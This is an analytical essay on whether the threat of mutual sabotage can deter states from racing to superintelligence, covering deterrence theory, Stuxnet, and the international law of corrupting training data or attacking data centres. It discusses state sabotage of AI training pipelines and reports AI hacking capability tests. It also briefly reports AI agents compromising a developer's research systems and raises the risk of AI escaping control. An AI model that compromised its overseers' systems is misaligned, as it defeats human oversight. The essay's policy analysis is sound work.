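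Another of Lindsay's conclusions is more helpful to the proposal. He finds that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact and the attacker therefore has good reason to avoid open force. That describes two nuclear powers better than it describes the United States and Iran. Two nuclear powers would therefore be more likely to choose quiet sabotage over missiles, as Hendrycks and colleagues also expect, though the sabotage would be no more likely to work.

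### Delay and prevention

Stuxnet is good evidence that a capable state can infiltrate a guarded foreign project and interfere with it for years before anyone there understands what is happening. Nothing about AI rules out a similar operation, and weak security at AI companies may make one easier. The delay could also matter more. Two years made little visible difference to Iran's programme because Iran was in no hurry, but the leading AI developers may be only months apart, so the leader could lose its lead if a training run were spoiled.

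Preventing a rival from ever finishing is much harder, and Stuxnet is not an example of it. Natanz went on enriching uranium, and sabotage of the site continued. A list compiled by the United States Institute of Peace includes explosions there in 2020 and 2021, the second of which damaged underground centrifuges. MIRI describes a similar pattern in two tabletop exercises about AI, in which players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but did not stop, even in games that allowed missile strikes. These games are weak evidence because they reflect what their designers and players believe, and MIRI says that the sample is limited.

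Langner doubts that even a far more violent attack would have stopped Iran. He argues that Iran had so many spare centrifuges that it would have lost no more than about two years if every running one had broken at once. He cites Pakistan, where an earthquake in 1981 destroyed about 4,000 centrifuges and the government still went on to build a bomb. An AI developer whose data centre burned down would be in a similar position if it still had its researchers, a copy of its weights and a government willing to find it more chips.

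## Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a determined rival

A threat that can only delay a project may still deter a rival if the rival expects to end up worse off than if it had never begun. In April 2025 MIRI listed seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet, drawing on deterrence research including the work of Michael Mazarr at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
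2. The deterring state can see when the rival crosses it.
3. The deterring state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders take costs and benefits into account when they decide.

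MIRI's example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to dissuade China from invading Taiwan. China could hardly hide an invasion fleet, and the start of an invasion would be obvious in a way that no step in AI research is. MIRI considers this lack of a clear and observable red line the main weakness of MAIM. It also doubts that sabotage could do enough damage, or that the damage would outweigh what the rival hoped to gain. MAIM is strongest on this last point, because cautious leaders may refuse to take a risk even when the odds are good.

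### Where to draw the line

The proponents' main red line is an intelligence recursion, which MIRI thinks is too late. A developer whose AI systems are capable of a recursion could start one whenever it chose, and might soon have a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would have to notice and respond before then. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

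Months may be enough for a state to carry out an attack it has already prepared. But in those months its intelligence agency would also have to discover the recursion and convince the head of government. The proponents also want the state to try milder measures first, and it would need time to see how the rival reacted.

An earlier line would leave a wider margin, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on one once they have inspections to back it. But MIRI points out that AI abilities tend to improve together. If a company trains a model to program better, the model will probably also get better at AI research, even if the company did not intend it. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can extend its abilities after training. A line early enough to be safe would therefore restrict some ordinary commercial development.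 MIRI accepts that consequence, while the proponents of MAIM want to avoid it.

A rival can also approach any line in steps each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the best public record of such steps. The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

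In a sequel that November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

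None of this is an intelligence recursion as the proponents define it, because humans still direct the work, but nobody will be able to say exactly when it becomes one. At 46 percent, a rival has no case for an attack. At 95 percent, with a few people still choosing the topics and approving the plans, the case would depend on how much those people contributed, which outsiders could hardly judge. A developer could keep them on just to avoid formally meeting the definition.

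Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs this much precision. They point out that the law restrains people even though it relies on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney notes that nobody has told Russia exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its drones, but argues that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

Both comparisons show that a vague limit can deter, but they fit AI poorly. Courts decide what was reasonable and the parties have to accept the ruling, but nobody would judge between two great powers. A drone over another country's territory is also clearly trespassing, whereas automating research is lawful and profitable at every stage. A developer therefore always has a reason to go a little further and no good way to tell which step would provoke an attack.

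### Seeing how far a rival has got

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. States can count a rival's chips and data centres, but Arnold doubts that these figures measure progress, since a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior American officials said that it had surprised them.

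Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models, some of them at several sites. Espionage also causes tension, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal some of the means of building it.

Mistakes in either direction would be harmful. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a bid for dominance. They might also miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. A government that fears missing a breakthrough will be tempted to strike on weak evidence.

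Proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it will not see that activity until the threat has secured inspections. A state could instead threaten what it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unconnected with AI. MIRI compares this to blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

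Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that the talks and inspections they propose would reduce them. They are right that the race creates these dangers, but that doesn't show that a threat of sabotage would work when it depends on such poor information.

Deterrence depends on what the rival expects, and a government that wanted to run a recursion in secret would have to be confident that no researcher, supplier or hacked computer would reveal it. Few governments could be confident of that while security at AI companies is so weak. OpenAI has even published much of what a foreign intelligence service would want to know about its automation. Arnold thinks that spying is easier for China, because Western laboratories have lax security and the Chinese state is freer to watch its own people for spies. Chinese companies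 publish many of their models, but an American agency would find it harder to get inside their laboratories.

### Reaching enough of the project

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this directly. Mazarr is considering attacks on a country's whole AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja are considering attacks on the few projects at the frontier. A handful of successful attacks might well disrupt those projects, though the effect would depend largely on whether the work could move elsewhere.

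Some of the research in an intelligence recursion could continue after an attack, in places that the attacker had never identified. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. It notes that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. An intelligence recursion would consist largely of running many copies of a trained model as researchers, and such sites could host some of them. Attacks on the largest sites would still slow the recursion, because each new model would need a large data centre for its training.

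Colgan and colleagues also cite two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. State A's attack on the power plant, the third test case, might therefore cut off the town and its hospital while the data centre kept running, at least until its fuel ran out.

Discovering an intrusion can delay an AI developer even if the intruder breaks nothing. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training because it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models for two weeks. This gives some idea of how much an interruption can delay a developer, although it did not involve an attack by a foreign state.

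In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59 percent, but other models received enough extra chips to make up about 85 percent of the drop. Sabotage that blocks one project and leaves the chips intact may only change what the developer works on. Such sabotage could satisfy a rival that fears one particular project, but it would do little for one that fears falling behind in AI generally.

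### AI that breaks into networks

Falling costs may weaken the objection that there are too many targets. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the design had gone through a security review. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

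Conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, progress over eight months was very fast.

For a state planning sabotage, the price of an attempt matters more than the skill. Stuxnet showed that great powers could already get into well-guarded networks, but such operations needed scarce specialists and long preparation. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, a state can make many at once, against every company connected with a rival's project. After getting in, the intruder still has to do lasting damage while engineers watch the work closely, and AISI's test did not cover that.

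The same abilities help defenders. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The agency has since seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though they exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far the victims seem to be mainly organisations that neglected basic precautions.

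AI developers have the strongest models before anyone else does. The leading project is the most important one for MAIM to stop, and its owner could use unreleased models to search its own systems for flaws while rivals attacked with older ones. Mazarr goes further, arguing that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking at all. Cheap AI hacking probably makes sabotage easier now, but it is much less clear whether it would still do so close to the red line, where the threat has to work.

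### Whether an attacker would dare

A state may be able to attack and still hold back for fear of the response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney give seven reasons why nuclear deterrence has held. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons survive, and they will almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and everyone understands the situation. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and that the other three conditions are doubtful.

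Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Their objection holds for the survival of weapons and perhaps for attribution. But a state that strikes first needs a clear trigger, good visibility and a successful attack at least as much as one that retaliates. One defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, granted that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

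Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a rival could deter the sabotage itself. The American government indicated in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy in defence of vague red lines, but it also counts against their argument. If an ambiguous threat deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on the data centres that depend on it. This objection is weakest for hidden tampering and strongest for attacks that wreck a data centre, black out a town or use missiles.

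Delaney estimates the chance of each step in a scenario where the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

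The figures are one analyst's judgements. They are less independent than multiplying them implies, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. They still show how a scheme can fail even when each of its steps is more likely than not.

### What the rival stands to lose

A few days after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a simpler difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so it is hard to see why the threat should make anyone stop.

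Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and the project costs 5. These numbers, and those that follow, are illustrative and don't come from a published source. If the state has a 0.5 chance of success without interference, its expected gain from continuing is 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If sabotage leaves it with 40 percent of that chance, the expected gain falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 15. Sabotage has removed two-thirds of the gain, but the state still does better by continuing than by stopping.

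| Assumption | Expected gain from continuing |
|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 |
| Sabotage leaves 40% of the chance | 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 15 |
| Sabotage leaves 10% of the chance | 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 0 |
| Sabotage leaves nothing | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Sabotage leaves 40%, and winning is worth 1,000 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = 195 |
| Sabotage leaves 40%, and the project costs 25 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 25 = −5 |

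The objection from RAND is nearly right. Even perfect sabotage leaves the state only 5 worse off than if it had stopped, because it loses only the money it spent. That loss is enough to deter a careful government, but it disappears if the sabotage leaves even a tenth of the original chance of winning. The larger the prize, the closer to perfect the sabotage has to be. If winning is worth 1,000, the state should continue unless sabotage removes more than 99 percent of its chance.

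The deterring state can try to close the gap with punishment. In the basic case, the rival's expected loss from punishment must be more than 15. If the rival sees only a one-in-four chance of being punished, the punishment itself must take away more than 60. The rival may also value stopping at less than 0, because someone else might then win. If it values stopping at −20, its expected loss from punishment must be more than 35.

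Weak denial therefore pushes a state towards threatening punishment. It cannot make its sabotage more thorough at will, since that depends on how well the rival protects its sites, but it can always threaten greater harm. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic and considers it a serious drawback, because threats of punishment are generally less stable than threats of denial and more likely to escalate. Some sabotage does both, however. An attack that ruins a data centre's chips also punishes their owner by destroying whatever it would have earned from them, while altering training data punishes the owner much less.

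In reply to RAND's objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a rival that does not stop would have to spend heavily on protection. Suppose the rival in the example spends 10 on it, which raises the share of its chance of success that survives sabotage from 40 to 60 percent. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 15, the same as before. If the same money raises the share to 80 percent, the gain rises to 25. Forcing a rival to protect itself therefore helps the deterring state only if protection is expensive or works badly, and against a superpower it probably does work badly at present.

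A broader objection comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Two nuclear powers that hold their fire are in one, because whichever launched first would bring about its own destruction. On this argument, mutual restraint in AI is not an equilibrium, because superintelligence is a prize of perhaps unlimited value and sabotage only lowers the odds of winning it, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

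The argument that an unlimited prize makes any chance of winning worth any loss would also justify gambling on every war that might possibly end in world domination, and governments do not behave like that. MIRI accepts that a cautious leadership might stop even when the average result favours continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise do not believe that a state would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it expected the response they describe.

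Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more moderate result. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. Countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they see in rushing. When the risks look larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

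The calculation above supports this. Suppose that three successes in ten end in a loss of control, which is as bad for the state as winning is good. A success is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, and the expected gain under sabotage falls from 15 to 3, so a much smaller punishment would be enough to deter the state. Persuading a rival's leaders that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore deter them as much as considerable sabotage would. But MIRI warns that a government which expects disaster if it loses the race may accept risks that it would normally refuse. It may also let private companies press ahead, because it might lose its lead if it interfered.

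### Osirak and attacks that spur a programme

An attack can also change how much the target wants to succeed, which the calculation leaves out. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, reassessed the raid in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) using new Iraqi sources, and concluded that it had led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and it ran the programme very inefficiently. Even so, it was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later.

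Defenders of the raid reply that those ten years mattered most. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The two views are compatible. The raid made Iraq more determined but made its task harder, and the delay proved valuable because of a war nobody had planned in 1981.

Something similar could happen in AI. Private companies now lead the field, and governments have mostly not intervened. A serious attack on one of these companies might persuade its government to take over the work, hide it and pay for its defence. This would resemble the "Manhattan Project" that the proponents of MAIM set out to prevent. The attacker would then need to reach an agreement before that project caught up.

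## Where international law places sabotage below an armed attack

Twelve days after the Osirak raid, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Israel had claimed self-defence, but Iraq had no bomb yet. A missile strike on a data centre would face the same objection. Hidden sabotage is harder to judge because the states that wrote the Charter in 1945 had armies and bombs in mind.

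Lawyers distinguish four levels of hostile act between states. A breach of sovereignty infringes a state's authority over its own territory. A prohibited intervention coerces a state in a matter it may decide freely. The third level is the use of force, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids both using force and threatening it. An armed attack is the gravest use of force, and only an armed attack gives the victim the right under Article 51 to use force in self-defence. If sabotage stays below that level, the victim may not lawfully respond with force, but the sabotage may still be unlawful at one of the lower levels.

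### The Nicaragua judgment and the Tallinn Manual

The leading judgment on these distinctions came after Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours, attacking its ports and oil installations, and supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had used force by mining the harbours, attacking ports, and arming and training the contras. The court held that merely giving the contras money was an intervention in Nicaragua's affairs but not a use of force.

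The court distinguished an armed attack from a lesser use of force by the operation's "scale and effects". It contrasted an armed attack with a "mere frontier incident" but did not specify how much damage separates the two.

For cyberattacks, lawyers rely heavily on the Tallinn Manual, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia commissioned from groups of legal experts. The first edition, published in 2013, covered cyber warfare, and Tallinn Manual 2.0 added peacetime operations in 2017. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor who belonged to both expert groups, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen 2018) that all the experts had to agree on every rule, while a commentary records their disagreements. More than fifty states discussed drafts of the second edition with the experts, but the manual contains only the experts' opinion of the law and is not legally binding.

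The court had used scale and effects only to identify armed attacks. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* that the experts also applied them to the lower threshold of a use of force. Under their test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that qualifies as one. For operations that cause no damage or injury, the experts listed factors that governments would probably consider, such as how severe the consequences are, how quickly and directly they follow, how deeply the intruders penetrate, and whether armed forces are involved. Germany, Canada and Norway are among the governments that have since adopted some version of this approach.

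### Whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyberattack can break

Rule 4 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. One of its examples is an agent who uses a USB stick to put malicious software into equipment on another state's soil. The rule also covers other people whose conduct is legally attributable to the attacking state. If State A recruited one of State B's engineers to corrupt training data from inside the building, the operation would probably break the rule. Remote intrusions from State A are a harder case because the intruders never enter State B.

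Governments disagree about whether international law has a separate rule against violating a state's sovereignty in cyberspace. France declared in 2019 that a state violates French sovereignty if it penetrates French computer systems or causes effects on French territory by digital means. Britain's attorney general took the opposite position in 2018, that sovereignty is a principle underlying other rules, such as the one against intervention, and that no separate rule against violating it exists in cyberspace. A later attorney general repeated this in 2022. The United States is closer to Britain. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, quotes the Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2020 that not all infringements of sovereignty in cyberspace seem to be unlawful.

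Jensen takes a position between the two. States apply sovereignty differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and Jensen expects them to adapt it to cyberspace too. For example, states outlaw foreign spying under their domestic laws but have not treated it as a violation of sovereignty in itself.

In France's view, State A breaks international law as soon as its hackers enter State B's systems to alter the training data. Britain would consider the operation unlawful only if it amounted to a prohibited intervention or something graver. A government that takes the British view could not complain of a breach of sovereignty if a foreign agency spoiled a training run on its own territory.

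### The case that altering training data may be lawful

Jensen and Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, make the most direct legal argument for sabotaging AI training. In their summary of it in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to train its AI systems, and say that they are not recommending it.

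They think most cyber operations are unlikely to count as a use of force, including data corruption and some operations that disrupt a service or make it unavailable. The United States would therefore not need to show that it was acting in self-defence.

Corn and Jensen then turn to intervention, which requires that the operation coerce the other state and that it concern a matter reserved for that state to decide. Who owns the data may affect whether the matter is reserved, but it has little to do with coercion. Corrupting the data is not coercive in itself, and Corn and Jensen say the result depends on what the attacker intends to achieve.

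They find no rule against sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could slow China's AI development without breaking international law, provided it neither amounted to force nor coerced China.

Corn and Jensen also think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so the United States could not respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach. The United States could take only actions that would be lawful against any country at any time, which might include subtly changing a data set but would not include ruining a data centre.

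The weak point in the permissive half of the argument is that Corn and Jensen discuss force and intervention but never treat sovereignty as a separate obstacle. This is consistent with their other writing, since Corn has argued that sovereignty is not an enforceable rule and Jensen thinks it is flexible. But a government that agrees with France that sovereignty is an enforceable rule would reject their conclusion.

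They also point to a long history of peacetime sabotage. In the early 1980s, they write, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that eventually led to a pipeline disaster. Such episodes are poor evidence that sabotage is lawful. Customary international law develops from practice that states believe the law permits or requires, and a government that hides and denies its sabotage is not claiming a right to do it.

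### Whether sabotage under MAIM is coercive

Under Corn and Jensen's test, corrupting data may be coercive if the attacker intends to "dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected prerogative". An attack under MAIM seems designed to do both, by threatening the rival and then ruining its project.

The Nicaragua judgment supports this reading. The American government had said openly that it wanted Nicaragua to change its policy and behaviour. The International Court of Justice found that the United States intended to coerce Nicaragua, and did not think it necessary to decide whether the United States also wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. A state that published an escalation ladder for AI would be providing similar evidence of its intent to coerce.

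The court also held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. If a government may freely decide how many missiles to build, it may presumably also decide whether to build a superintelligence. The rule against intervention less clearly protects a private company's commercial model, because the state may have decided only to leave the company alone. The rule therefore most clearly protects state-run bids for dominance, which are the projects MAIM is meant to stop.

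A defender of sabotage could reply that nobody can be coerced without knowing it. If State B's engineers blame themselves for a weak model, State A has neither pressured State B's government nor demanded anything from it, and may only want to keep up. This reply holds only if coercion requires bending another government's will. The second half of Corn and Jensen's test implies that depriving a state of control over its own affairs is enough. Britain's 2022 statement also refers to depriving a state of its freedom of control, so even Britain, the government best known for denying that there is a rule of sovereignty, might regard the tampering as an unlawful intervention.

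The reply also creates a problem for MAIM. Sabotage is most plausibly lawful when the rival never notices it, but sabotage that goes unnoticed cannot deter anyone. Once State A lets State B know why its model failed and what will happen if it tries again, the operation includes a demand and is coercive under either meaning.

### Stuxnet and the threshold of force

The law is much clearer when an operation causes physical damage. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts behind the first Tallinn Manual unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. They reasoned that an operation that destroys or damages objects is plainly a use of force, whatever the tool. They disagreed about whether the damage to the centrifuges, with no reported injuries, was severe enough to count as an armed attack.

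James Lewis, a specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected in the same article that a cyberattack will generally not be an act of force and that the experts were far ahead of what states actually do. Governments have indeed been reluctant to commit themselves, and Corn and Jensen note that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force. But this silence has other explanations, since Iran's leaders wanted to play down the damage and the suspected attackers could not defend the operation as lawful without admitting to it.

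Unlike most states, the United States regards every unlawful use of force as an armed attack, which allows the victim to respond with force. Schmitt finds this less convincing than the majority view, which reserves the term for the gravest uses of force. But for an attacker, the victim's view may matter more than the majority's. If China wrecked the cooling in an American data centre, the United States could claim a right to respond with force, though most other states would dispute it.

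France has gone furthest in treating non-physical harm as a use of force or an armed attack. It said in 2019 that a cyber operation without physical effects may be a use of force, for example if it penetrates military systems to weaken French defences. On that view, corrupting the data for a model that the armed forces will use could count as force, although Corn and Jensen think data corruption in general is unlikely to qualify. France also accepts that significant economic damage can amount to an armed attack. Few governments have said this, and the Dutch foreign ministry wrote in 2019 that there was no international consensus on attacks that kill nobody and destroy nothing.

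### Self-defence before an attack

A state may lawfully use force in another state's territory with that state's consent, with the authorisation of the Security Council, or in self-defence. State B would almost certainly not consent to an attack on its own project. The Security Council is unlikely to authorise an attack on the United States, China or Russia, because each can veto its resolutions. A state attacking a project in one of those countries would therefore have to justify the attack as self-defence.

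Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act shortly before an attack, which they call anticipatory self-defence. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on this in the Nicaragua case, because neither side had raised it. The classic formula comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, writing in 1842 about a British raid into American territory that had destroyed a rebel supply ship, the *Caroline*. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

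Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser test, which would let a state act during its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is still some way off. This partly fits the argument for MAIM, since a rival that has completed an intelligence recursion may soon be impossible to stop. But the experts also required that the attacker be clearly committed to launching an armed attack, and State A's fear of what State B will be able to do does not establish that commitment.

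The danger of losing control of an AI fits the law of self-defence even less well. If State B's AI escaped from its developers and harmed people abroad, it would be strange to call the catastrophe an armed attack by State B, which would probably be among the victims.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it was protecting El Salvador. The International Court of Justice found that the American measures were not necessary, partly because they began months after El Salvador had repelled the rebels' main offensive. A state that attacked an AI project would have to show that negotiation, economic pressure and milder interference could not have dealt with the danger.

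### Countermeasures

Countermeasures require an earlier breach of international law by the other side. The first Tallinn Manual gives the example of a state that disrupts the power station at a neighbour's dam to force the neighbour to release more water. The neighbour could respond by interfering with the first state's irrigation controls, which would otherwise be unlawful. An AI project is not normally a breach of this kind, so sabotaging it could not normally be justified as a countermeasure.

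If State B has sabotaged State A's project first, however, State A could take countermeasures. These would have to be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and designed to make State B stop. Most experts think they could not involve force. A few, following an opinion by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the court, would allow limited force in response to an attack that falls short of an armed attack.

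Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the other state to stop, give notice of its plans, and offer to negotiate. This is awkward for covert sabotage, because if State A announced that it was about to interfere with a training run, State B's engineers would check their data. The rules allow urgent countermeasures without notice when a state needs them to preserve its rights, and Britain has said since 2018 that a state need not always give notice before responding to a cyberattack. A state could therefore sometimes keep the timing and method of its countermeasure secret. A countermeasure that the other side was never meant to notice would be much harder to justify, because a government cannot respond to pressure it does not know about.

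### The plea of necessity

Necessity suits the argument for MAIM better than the other excuses, because it does not require the target state to have done anything wrong. Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility lets a state break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community as a whole. An AI that might escape human control could, in principle, be such a peril.

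The conditions are strict, however. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that ecological danger entitled it to abandon work on dams on the Danube. The court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable. Experts disagree widely about whether a superintelligence would escape control, so State A could hardly meet that standard. State A would also have to show that nothing else, including talks, could work. A state loses the plea if it helped to create the danger, which would be a problem for any government racing to build the same technology.

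Even a successful plea of necessity would probably not excuse the more destructive attacks. It is very doubtful that necessity can ever justify force, and cutting off a town's electricity might itself harm an essential interest. At most, the plea might cover a limited operation that broke nothing.

### Whether the threat is lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. This is another difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an armed attack, which may be lawful self-defence, while a state that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre threatens force against a country that has attacked nobody.

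Preparing for an attack is not in itself a threat. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border amounted to a threat of force. The first Tallinn Manual says that a state does not threaten another merely by developing the ability to conduct massive cyberattacks on it. If the state's leader announces that it will use that ability against the other state, even conditionally, it violates the prohibition on threats of force. A red line backed by destructive cyberattacks or missiles is a conditional announcement of this kind.

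The proponents of MAIM want the escalation ladder to be common knowledge, which pushes a government towards making an unlawful threat. The government could reduce the legal risk in two ways, though both weaken the threat. It could announce only the mildest steps, such as tampering with data, which is probably not a threat of force but may still be coercive. It could also leave its intentions vague, as Hendrycks and Khoja partly recommend for other reasons, which would make a breach of the law harder to prove.

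A government might run little legal risk in practice by making such threats. Lubin considers the law on threats, coercion and force too undeveloped to regulate preparations for war, and cites another scholar's view that the rules on threats cover little beyond the most blatant. Planting malicious software in a rival's networks in peacetime for later use, which Lubin also discusses, may violate sovereignty, although governments disagree about that too. Many of the cyberattacks in MAIM would depend on such preparation, so the dispute between France and Britain could arise years before any sabotage took place.

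### The four test cases

The table applies the four levels to the test cases. It leaves aside the excuses, none of which State A could easily use.

| Test case | Breach of sovereignty | Prohibited intervention | Use of force | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training data | Disputed | Disputed: depends on whether it is coercive | Unlikely, though France leaves room for it | No |
| Wrecked data centre | Yes, for states that accept the rule | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
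| Power plant | Yes, for states that accept the rule | Probably | Disputed if nothing breaks and nobody is hurt | Disputed, and more likely if patients die |
| Missile strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The altered training data is the only case that State A could plausibly defend as lawful. State A would have to reject the French view of sovereignty and show that it did not mean to coerce State B. If it used an agent inside State B's building, it would also have to address the manual's USB example.

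The attack on the data centre closely resembles Stuxnet because it destroys equipment and injures nobody. The experts who agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force would have to say the same here, but they might well divide again over whether it was an armed attack. Advanced chips are expensive, so the financial loss could be far greater than at Natanz, and State B could use that to argue that it was an armed attack.

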